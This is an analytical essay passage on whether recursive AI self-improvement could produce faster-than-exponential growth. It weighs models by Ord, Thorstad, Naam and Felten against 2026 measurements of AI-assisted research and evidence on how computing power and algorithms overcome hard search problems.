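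Discrete generations make such growth much more likely. A differential equation assumes that every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the next one. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. If A_n is the capability of generation n, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 2. The next generations have capabilities of 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. The solution to the corresponding differential equation would reach infinity after half a unit of time. With separate generations, capability stays finite after any finite number of steps, because each step adds a finite amount. If each generation takes at least some fixed minimum time, there can be no singularity, however much each one improves on the last.

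Generations could also get shorter. Let T_n be the time that generation n takes and ΔA_n the capability that it adds. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite time.
- The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite, so capability rises above every limit.

Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described an example of faster-than-exponential growth in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work needed for the next doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes half a year. The times 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, so speed would grow without limit within four years.

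Shorter generations matter more than larger gains. If generation n takes 1/n years, the total time is infinite, so even enormous gains in each generation can't produce a singularity. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n in generation n is enough to produce one.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but they affect only a small part of AI development and would probably soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades. Eth and Davidson point out that developers could use efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish a run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute.

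A minimum generation time would turn Solomonoff's singularity into a fast exponential. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five doublings take just under four years and each later one takes a month. After that, speed grows about 4,000-fold a year. Ord considers a similar path plausible for AI, in which progress is exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the generations, becomes exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

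Observers couldn't identify a singularity from rising growth rates alone. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but never reach a singularity. The outcome depends on how f behaves at every higher level of A, which observers can't determine from measurements over a limited period. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading companies to report their generation times.

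The choice of scale matters less here than for exponential growth, because if A goes to infinity at some date, log A does too.

### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but argues that nobody has justified the growth rates needed to go far beyond it. In a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, for instance, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims this strong need very strong evidence. He compares them with a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

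His other objections concern what would slow the loop:

- **Harder ideas.** Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research.
- **Bottlenecks.** If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast.
- **Physical limits.** Shrinking transistors run into problems with heat, cost and the size of atoms.
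- **Weak returns to computing power.** In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power produced at best linear gains in performance.

Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that any increase in intelligence leads to at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's evidence was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person did not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that it concerns Turing's skill at design, which many equally intelligent people lacked.

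The models of Jones, Eth and Davidson already include ideas getting harder to find. Their results depend on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to compensate, and in semiconductors it might have. At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so maintaining the pace took 18 times as much research effort, or about four doublings. That is roughly five doublings of chip performance for each doubling of research effort, consistent with Eth and Davidson's estimates of 5 to 7 for hardware. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues more generally that progress can accelerate even as each improvement takes more work, if more people or machines can work in parallel and reuse earlier results.

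Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the scale, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. He challenges his opponents to name a plausible metric that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, although it does not measure general intelligence.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger, but it supports a limit on the size of an acceleration and doesn't rule one out. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

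None of these replies shows that rapid growth would last. Thorstad grants that returns may be high at particular moments but asks for evidence that they would stay high through many rounds of improvement. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect a ceiling just above human ability, because humans are probably only the first species intelligent enough to do science. That argument leaves room for further progress, but it doesn't show that returns to research would stay above 1. Hard computational problems might also lower those returns.

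### What the 2026 measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or in the number of human researchers. Their condition uses elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop is strong enough if this product exceeds 1:

(returns to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability)

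Returns of 1.5, for example, would not be enough if the other two elasticities were each 0.8, because the product would be 0.96.

The first factor may itself be close to the threshold. According to estimates the researchers collected, staff at leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If research inputs triple every year, algorithmic progress of 3× a year implies returns of 1, while progress of 10× a year implies about 2. Published estimates of algorithmic progress span that range.

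For AI research done by AI to make growth faster than exponential, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The actual figure since the launch of coding agents has been about 9%, according to a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers at AI companies. METR's time horizon doubles about every five points, so research productivity would have to double each time the horizon doubles. At 9% a point, it rises by only about 54%.

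Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the 9% figure has been rising. In a research note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say the calibration is very loose and a first draft. They list several bottlenecks that could end an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

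AI companies have published more direct signs that AI is speeding up their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from copying code snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI* uses Anthropic's figures to report that its model Claude now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5%, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

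These figures measure code and spending, not progress in AI. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. If output per person can rise eightfold without doubling the pace of progress, either writing code was not the main constraint on research or much of the extra code had little value.

A contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible gives a more direct comparison between people and AI. According to The Decoder, METR found that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, and that each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each to improve it. AI agents had so far made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham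 and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

If AI can improve only some parts of AI development, growth may speed up only temporarily. Suppose two necessary stages of training each use half of the compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing. Total compute then falls by about half, and further progress on that stage adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new model designs. AI might also become much better at research on algorithms but not at other work, in which case the wider economy might not grow faster.

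Revenue that pays for more chips and data could strengthen the loop. In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, the effects of this revenue add to the software loop, and the total must exceed 1 for growth to be faster than exponential. A return of 9% against a requirement of 15% puts the software loop at about 0.6, so the revenue loops would have to add more than about 0.4. They would also work more slowly, because companies have to sell products and build data centres before the extra compute can contribute to research.

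## How much does more computing power help with hard search problems?

Revenue can pay for more computing power, but how much that helps depends on how quickly the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Practical searches often do far better than the theoretical worst case.

### From computing power to problem size

Suppose a computer can carry out B steps in the time available, and an algorithm takes n^k steps on a problem of size n. The largest problem it can solve is the one for which n^k equals B:

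n = B^(1/k)

If the algorithm takes 2^n steps, the limit is instead:

n = log₂ B

If the step budget B doubles every year and a problem of size n takes n² steps, the largest solvable size grows by a factor of √2, or 41%, each year. If the problem takes n³ steps, the solvable size grows 26% a year. If it takes 2^n steps, the solvable size rises by one unit a year, because doubling B adds 1 to log₂ B. The table starts from a budget of a trillion steps.

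| Years | Cost n² | Cost n³ | Cost 2^n | Cost 1.1^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 10,000 | 40 | 290 |
| 10 | 32 million | 101,000 | 50 | 363 |
| 20 | 1 billion | 1 million | 60 | 435 |

The work in the last column also grows exponentially, but by only 10% for each extra unit of size. The solvable size still rises by a fixed amount each year, about seven units. A better algorithm can therefore help far more than better hardware. Replacing a 2^n algorithm with a 1.1^n algorithm immediately raises the limit from 40 to 290, which would take 250 years of annual doublings in computing power with the old algorithm.

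*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes weather forecasting as a practical example of polynomial cost and chess as one of exponential cost. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks, and doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes about eight times the computation, so the cost grows roughly as the cube of the resolution (n³). The European forecasting centre refined its grid from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, an improvement of about 9% a year. By the n³ rule, that requires about 29% more computing power each year.

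A chess program looks ahead through possible moves. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. Each extra move of lookahead therefore takes ten times the computing power. The programs that Thompson and colleagues studied used 38% more computing power each year. In this example, that growth would add one move about every seven years. Real programs do better because they skip unpromising moves.

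### Why the worst case can mislead

The hardest inputs to a problem may never come up in practice. The essayist Gwern lists this among several ways around worst-case results in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues that complexity theory does not keep AI weak.

One of his examples is Quicksort, a method for sorting a list. It picks one item, splits the rest into smaller and larger items, and repeats the process on each part. Sorting a million items usually takes about 25 million comparisons, but takes about half a trillion if the method always picks the smallest item. If it picks items at random, no particular list is reliably slow to sort.

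Randomisation can also save time if the user accepts a small chance of error. If a quick test misses a fault at most a quarter of the time, the chance that twenty independent runs all miss it is less than one in a trillion.

A program can also save work by using special structure in a problem. Any method that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs about n·log n comparisons in the worst case, but if the items are whole numbers of limited length, a program can sort them digit by digit in time proportional to n. Accepting a good answer instead of the best one may also reduce the work enormously.

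These methods work well on satisfiability (SAT), an NP-hard problem. The task is to determine whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With n variables there are 2^n combinations. Yet according to Gwern, engineers routinely use SAT solvers in computer security and to check programs, and planning problems translated into SAT can have millions of variables.

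In the early 1990s, the leading solvers guessed the value of one variable, worked out what followed, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s, developers added a way to learn from contradictions. If a solver finds that variables A and B can't both be true, it adds that fact to the formula and from then on skips every combination in which both are, a quarter of the total. The method helps most when contradictions involve only a few variables.

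### Old solvers on new computers

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared the contributions of algorithms and hardware by running old solvers on a new computer and new solvers on an old one. The old computer had a Pentium III processor from 1999, and the new one dated from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved by three solvers, with the range in brackets.

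| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted the problems that at least one solver in a group had solved, both groups had 124. They concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

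Better hardware and better solvers also reinforced each other. Twenty years of hardware progress let the old solvers handle 27 more problems on average and the new solvers 97 more, so it is impossible to attribute a fixed share of the gains to each source. Fichte and colleagues suspect that developers had tuned some of the new solvers to modern hardware. The winner of a 2019 competition was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the three new solvers on the old one.

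Newer hardware barely helped some algorithms. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written to represent different periods. His basic solver, which had no learning, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his solver with learning went from 31 to 98. When another program simplified the formulas first, the basic solver also benefited from the new hardware, going from 4 problems to 45.

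The test may have favoured the new solvers, because its problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012 and developers had often used this set to tune their solvers. But Fichte and colleagues gave every solver only 512 megabytes of memory and excluded solvers that run on many processors at once, which held back the new computer. The number of problems solved doesn't measure their size, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the size of solvable problems has grown.

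### Longer tours

Records of the largest travelling salesman problems solved go back to 1954. With n cities there are (n − 1)!/2 possible tours. For 49 cities that is about 6 × 10^60, far too many to check one at a time.

Exact solvers avoid checking most tours by calculating a lower bound, a length that no tour can beat. They get it by solving an easier version of the problem, in which a route may include, say, half of one road and half of another. They then add rules that every real tour obeys, which raises the bound. If the bound is still below the length of the best tour found so far, they split the problem into cases, such as tours that use a certain road and tours that don't. Whenever the lower bound for a case is greater than the length of the best tour found so far, the solver discards that case without checking its tours.

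The University of Waterloo lists the largest problems that researchers had solved exactly:

| Year | Cities |
|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 |
| 1975 | 67 |
| 1980 | 318 |
| 1987 | 2,392 |
| 1994 | 7,397 |
| 2001 | 15,112 |
| 2006 | 85,900 |

Between 1954 and 1975, the record rose by less than one city a year, as we would expect if running time grew exponentially with the number of cities. From 1975 to 2006, it doubled about every three years. Faster computers alone could not have produced that growth with a 2^n algorithm, because a thousandfold increase in speed would have added only ten cities. Better algorithms made the running time on these particular maps grow much more slowly.

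That pace has not continued. At the earlier rate, exact solutions would have reached 1.9 million cities by about 2019. The 2006 record was an 85,900-city problem that came from chip design at Bell Laboratories, according to the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour*. Researchers have since found a provably shortest walking route around 81,998 bars, described in the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*. It is the largest problem based on road maps that anyone has solved, but it is slightly smaller than the 2006 record.

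The size of a problem is also a poor guide to its difficulty. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, finding the shortest tour of 49,687 British pubs took 250 years of processor time in 2018, spread over many processors. Finding the shortest tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments took 97 years of processor time in 2021. For a tour of 40,426 Japanese stores, solved in 2024, the solver examined 113,651 cases, although the number of possible tours has more than 168,000 digits.

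Settling for a nearly shortest tour makes much larger problems manageable. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 places around the world. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million kilometres long and at most 0.0471% (about 3,500 kilometres) longer than the shortest possible one. It is only 44 metres shorter than the previous record, and nobody has improved the lower bound on the shortest tour's length since 2007, so much of the gap may be due to a weak bound rather than a poor tour.

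The University of Waterloo's *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars* (2020) gives a much tighter result for an even larger problem. Bill Cook and Keld Helsgaun's tour is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest possible.

Good approximations are not always available. On maps like these, the direct route between two places is never longer than a route through a third, but if distances can be arbitrary, even guaranteeing a tour within a fixed multiple of the shortest length is NP-hard.

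### What AlphaFold shows about hardness

Protein folding was once an example of a problem that computers would struggle with. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and a moderate-sized one might have 10^300 possible shapes. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, cited folding when he argued that exponentially hard problems would hold back self-improving AI. Computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in simplified models of folding.

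DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 nevertheless predicts the shapes of many natural proteins accurately. In Thompson and colleagues' data, scores in a regular international test had reached 92 out of 100 by 2021, where 100 means the predicted shape matches the measured one.

AlphaFold learned from proteins whose structures scientists had already measured, and it predicts a shape without searching through all the possible shapes or proving that no other has lower energy. Natural proteins are also a special set of inputs, because evolution favours chains that fold reliably, while an arbitrary chain might have no stable shape.

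AlphaFold's success is therefore compatible with the NP-hardness results. It shows that a proof of worst-case hardness is weak evidence that a useful version of the problem can't be solved in practice. It doesn't show that NP-hard problems have fast exact algorithms, or that a similar system could handle the hardest artificial chains.

### Where hardness does limit computers

Some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory. In an online debate about Gwern's essay, gwern and lazygraduatestudent discussed cryptography, chaotic systems and exact play in Go. Lazygraduatestudent, who studies complexity theory, agreed that worst-case results have well-known limits but argued that many natural problems are still hard.

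Cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases are hard. The standard cipher AES has keys of at least 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 keys. A computer that tested a billion billion keys a second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. If its speed doubled every year, after about 43 years it would be fast enough to try them all within a year. Reaching the same point with a 256-bit key would take another 128 years. An attacker needs exponential growth in computing power to keep up with a linear increase in key length.

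This security depends on unproven assumptions, including that no much faster attack exists. It also protects only the encrypted message. Gwern pointed out that spies usually bypass the cipher, for example by breaking into the laptop used to type the message. Lazygraduatestudent replied that even a superintelligent AI would then need access to one of the devices, so it would not be all-powerful.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days. More computing power can make the model's grid finer, but it can't supply missing measurements. To estimate how uncertain the forecast is, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computation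 by 50 to 100.

Perfect play in Go may be permanently out of reach. Lazygraduatestudent wouldn't be surprised if a galaxy-sized quantum computer could run until the end of the universe without working out who wins from a randomly chosen position. But a program doesn't need perfect play to beat people. Thompson and colleagues give DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5135 and the human champion about 3800. Under the Elo formula, that gap means odds of about 2,000 to one in the program's favor.

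### Ten times the computing power in five fields

Thompson and colleagues measured how performance rose with computing power in the five fields that Thorstad lists. The table's last column gives the share of variation in performance that computing power statistically accounts for.

| Field | Change with 10× computing power | Data points | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
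| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | Error falls by 0.33°F | 22 | 94% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 33 | 85% |

Each equal gain takes another tenfold increase in computing power, so they expect progress to become much more expensive if chips stop getting cheaper.

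How weak these returns look depends partly on the units. The 242 Elo points that a chess program gains from a tenfold increase in computing power multiply its odds of winning by about four, so chess strength measured in odds follows a power law in computing power with an exponent of about 0.6. The scores for protein folding and drilling can't exceed 100%, so they can't keep rising by the same amount. A folding score of 92 that rose 6.7 points with each tenfold increase in computing power would pass 100 after two such increases.

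Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, and these fitted about as well as the original curves. For three-day weather forecasts, computing power accounts for 94% of the variation on the original curve and 92% on the power law. But halving the 2017 error of 3°F would take about 35,000 times the computing power on the original curve and about 300 million times on the power law. If computing power grew 50% a year, that would take about 26 years on the original curve and 48 years on the power law. Neither estimate accounts for the limits that chaos sets on forecasting.

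It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from computing power, because algorithms and measurements improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues reply that engineers in these fields test the effect directly, for example by running a weather model for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. These tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but not that it accounts for 94% of the improvement.

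In chess, a statistical fit that attributes 88% of the variation to computing power probably gives algorithms too little credit. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in the 1990s. But according to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single 1994 desktop computer. The figures for protein folding and oil are weaker still. Only five of about 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and of the four oil companies that the researchers meant to study, only BP had usable data.

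### Repeated attempts by language models

A language model can also search by trying a problem many times. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. This falls to 50% after about 0.69/p attempts, so a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt needs about 69 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once.

Completing longer tasks through repeated attempts takes a lot of computing power. Suppose again that one error ruins an attempt and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. The table shows the longest task for which there is a 50% chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

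| Attempts | Task length with 99% accuracy per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69 steps |
| 10 | 269 steps |
| 100 | 495 steps |
| 1,000 | 724 steps |

Each tenfold increase in attempts adds about 230 steps, so computing power has to grow exponentially for task length to grow linearly. An exponential rise in task length would therefore be very hard to sustain through repeated attempts alone. A model with its error rate cut to 0.1% can complete a task in one attempt that is almost as long as the original model can complete in a thousand attempts.

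The failure rate on any one problem should fall exponentially with repeated attempts, but results across a whole set of problems follow a different pattern. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The share solved kept rising smoothly, often roughly as a power law predicts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, investigated why the two patterns differ. They checked 128 mathematics problems from Brown and colleagues' data and found that the failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially.

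The power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Suppose the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After ten attempts on each problem, about 9% of the problems remain unsolved, and after 100 attempts, about 1%. If every problem instead had a 50% chance of success per attempt, only about 0.1% would remain after ten attempts. When difficulty varies, the model solves the easy problems quickly, and most of the problems left after k attempts have a chance of success below about 1/k per attempt.

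Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For large k, failures follow a power law k^(−b) if the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is close to zero. The reverse is also true under mild conditions. The exponent therefore depends as much on the hardest problems in the test as on the model, so the same model could have a different exponent on a different test.

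The law also fails in two cases. If every problem has at least some minimum chance of success, failures eventually fall exponentially with more attempts. If the model has no chance on some problems, the curve levels off before it reaches 100%. In Brown and colleagues' tests, none of the Pythia models, a family of small open models, solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts per problem.

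Estimating the exponent doesn't always require so many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to single-attempt success rates and calculated the power law from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting the power law directly.

The returns from more computing power can be large at first and then shrink quickly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, Brown and colleagues raised one 2024 model's success rate from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in one attempt. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, the model would have fixed nearly all of them within 50 attempts. A power law through the two results has an exponent of about 0.12, so halving the number of unsolved faults again would take about 370 times as many attempts. Two points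 can't confirm a power law, so this estimate is rough.

How a developer divides the attempts also matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) studies how many different problems a model solves with a fixed total of attempts. If the model works on each problem until it succeeds, a very hard one can use up all the remaining attempts. When the power law's exponent α is below 1, which is common, the number of problems solved this way grows only as the total number of attempts to the power α. With an exponent of 0.3, solving twice as many problems takes about ten times as many attempts.

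Meir and colleagues instead gave each problem one attempt, put failures at the back of the queue and removed problems once the model solved them. They proved that no other way of dividing independent attempts solves more problems on average. With an unlimited supply of new problems, the number solved grows in proportion to the number of attempts. Computing power is therefore more productive when there are many problems to choose from, but this doesn't make any particular hard problem easier, and the easy problems in a fixed set eventually run out.

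All these gains depend on recognising a correct answer. Programmers can run tests on code, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof, but many tasks have no such check. Brown and colleagues found that increasing the attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 on one set of mathematics problems raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used majority vote or another model's scores to choose one answer per problem, without knowing which were correct, the best improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

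## Does computational hardness rule out runaway self-improvement?

Some critics of the intelligence explosion argue that designing a better AI system is so hard that progress must slow down, however capable the AI doing the design becomes. Ramez Naam, the writer who used protein folding as an example of a hard problem, turned this argument into a simple model in 2014. Working through the model shows how hard design would have to be for the argument to succeed.

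### Naam's model

Naam said in Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?* that he fully believed machines could surpass people in principle, but he thought this was much harder and further away than enthusiasts did. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself to godlike intelligence almost at once.

Naam reasoned by analogy with computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take four times the work when the size doubles, which makes simulation at least an N² problem. Naam calculated that if designing intelligence is also an N² problem, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern quotes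 this calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI*.

The 70% figure assumes that reaching level I takes I² units of work and that an AI at level 2 can do 2 units, which gets it to √2, or 1.41, about 70% of its own level. By the same rule, a team at level 1 could have built only a level 1 AI, but in Naam's example it built one at level 2, so it must have been able to do 4 units of work. An AI twice as able as the team could do 8 units in the same time and reach √8, or 2.83, which is 41% above its own level. Gwern adds that an AI could always match its own level with little work by copying itself.

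Naam's follow-up post uses a better model. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research and development, and assumes that an entity at level 1 can build one at level 2. A reader, Paul Baumbart, charted what happens next for different levels of difficulty. Suppose that reaching level I costs I^m and that every generation has the same amount of time. Level 1 can then pay 2^m, and level I can pay I times as much, so the next generation reaches:

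I_next = (2^m · I)^(1/m) = 2 · I^(1/m)

The table follows this formula, with a similar one for a cost of e^I.

| Cost of level I | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | none |
| I² | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 4 |
| I³ | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| e^I | 1 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway.

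### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling depends on each generation having a time limit. If building an AI of level I takes I² units of work, an AI at level 4 that can do 16 units in one generation can only build another AI of level 4. With more time, it could build something better. If each AI takes as long as it needs to double its level, successive doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 periods, so growth is linear and has no ceiling.

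The formula also makes each generation start afresh, as if it had to rediscover everything that earlier generations knew. Suppose instead that work accumulates, so that reaching level I takes a total of W = I^m units of work since the beginning. With fixed computing power, an AI does research at a rate proportional to its level. In suitable units, dW/dt = I, and dividing by dW/dI = m·I^(m−1) gives:

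dI/dt = I^(2−m) / m

This is the earlier growth equation dA/dt = k·A^r, with r = 2 − m. Growth is faster than exponential if m is below 1 and exponential if m is 1. If m is 2, which is Naam's N² case, the right-hand side is a constant ½ and growth is linear. If m is 3, intelligence grows as the square root of time. Intelligence keeps rising for every value of m.

Computing power has not stayed fixed either. If it grows exponentially at rate g and research speeds up in proportion, then dW/dt = I·e^(gt). For any m above 1, the solution approaches:

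I ∝ e^(gt/(m−1))

So any polynomial difficulty allows exponential growth. Only a difficulty that itself rises exponentially, such as e^I, holds intelligence to roughly linear growth.

| Cost of level I | Naam's chart | Work accumulates, fixed computing power | Work accumulates, computing power doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Doubles each generation | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
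| I² | Levels off at 4 | Linear | Doubles every year |
| I³ | Levels off at 2.8 | Square root of time | Doubles every two years |
| e^I | Levels off at 3.1 | Roughly the logarithm of time | Rises by about 0.7 levels a year |

In the I² case, researchers of constant ability with the same growth in computing power would double the level every two years. Having AI do the research halves the doubling time, but growth stays exponential.

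Naam deliberately excluded general improvements in hardware, though he said the chart covered any hardware speed-up that the AI itself caused. That restriction is reasonable for asking whether an AI could take off within days on its existing machines, but it is a poor guide to an industry that buys more chips every year. If better AI earned enough money to raise computing power in proportion to I, even the I² case would give exponential growth.

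*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reaches Naam's conclusion with a different argument. It argues that the barriers to self-improvement through better algorithms are too high for an intelligence explosion. Growth would then depend on data and hardware, which the paper says may cost more to acquire as the system advances. Measured progress in algorithms has cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, which is some evidence against such high barriers. But people made those gains while the number of researchers and chips was also growing, so the figure doesn't measure what a system could achieve with fixed resources.

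### Does earlier work carry over?

Complexity theory offers some support for assuming that each generation of AI starts afresh. In the worst case, having the answer to a slightly smaller version of a problem may not make the problem easier to solve. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, cites proofs that for some problems, adjusting an optimal solution after the problem changes is as hard as finding one from scratch. If designing AI were like that, an AI's knowledge of its own design would help little in designing its successor.

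These proofs concern exact optimal solutions, but AI developers only need a system better than the last one. Developers often train a new model from scratch, but they reuse code, data and methods from earlier models.

Yampolskiy also gives an example of self-improvement that does run out. An optimising compiler is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, and it can rewrite itself. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, but after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain, because the compiler applies the same fixed set of tricks each time. A system that could also discover new tricks might keep improving, but each discovery would take work, and m describes how much.

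### Felten's equation

Ed Felten put his argument from chess ratings into a different equation on the CITP blog. If designing machines is like chess, the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

dI/dt = log I

Intelligence at time T then grows like T·log T, only slightly faster than linearly. A machine at level 10,000 would improve only twice as fast as a machine at level 100.

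The logarithm in Felten's equation comes from measuring chess strength on the Elo scale. If strength is measured by the odds of winning instead, it rises roughly as computing power to the power 0.6. If design ability followed that rule, the equation would be dI/dt = I^0.6, and intelligence would grow as T^2.5. Doubling the elapsed time would multiply intelligence by 5.7, while under Felten's equation it would only slightly more than double it. Both curves are slower than exponential, so his main conclusion holds on either scale, but growth is "barely more than linear" only on the Elo scale. Felten's equation also leaves out growth in computing power. If that growth is exponential and multiplies the rate of progress, intelligence grows at least exponentially.

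Before introducing the equation, Felten argued that the growth rate can't become infinite, and concluded that growth can't be faster than exponential. This doesn't follow, because growth can overtake every exponential and still be finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples.

Felten wrote that we can't know for sure whether machine design resembles chess, but he found it very plausible, having studied complexity theory. He claimed only to have cast doubt on Good's word "unquestionably", and he left it to believers in an explosion to explain where the necessary feedback would come from.

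### Why a theorem can't settle the rate

Felten called this "a question in computational complexity theory", which is true in the broad sense that the theory deals with how much more computers can achieve with more resources. But its theorems concern precisely defined problems with inputs of a given size. For sorting, the size is the number of items. Nobody has defined the inputs for "design an AI of intelligence I", and the level of intelligence isn't the size of an input. Naam's exponent of 2 is therefore an assumption, which he took from chemistry, where N measures the size of the problem.

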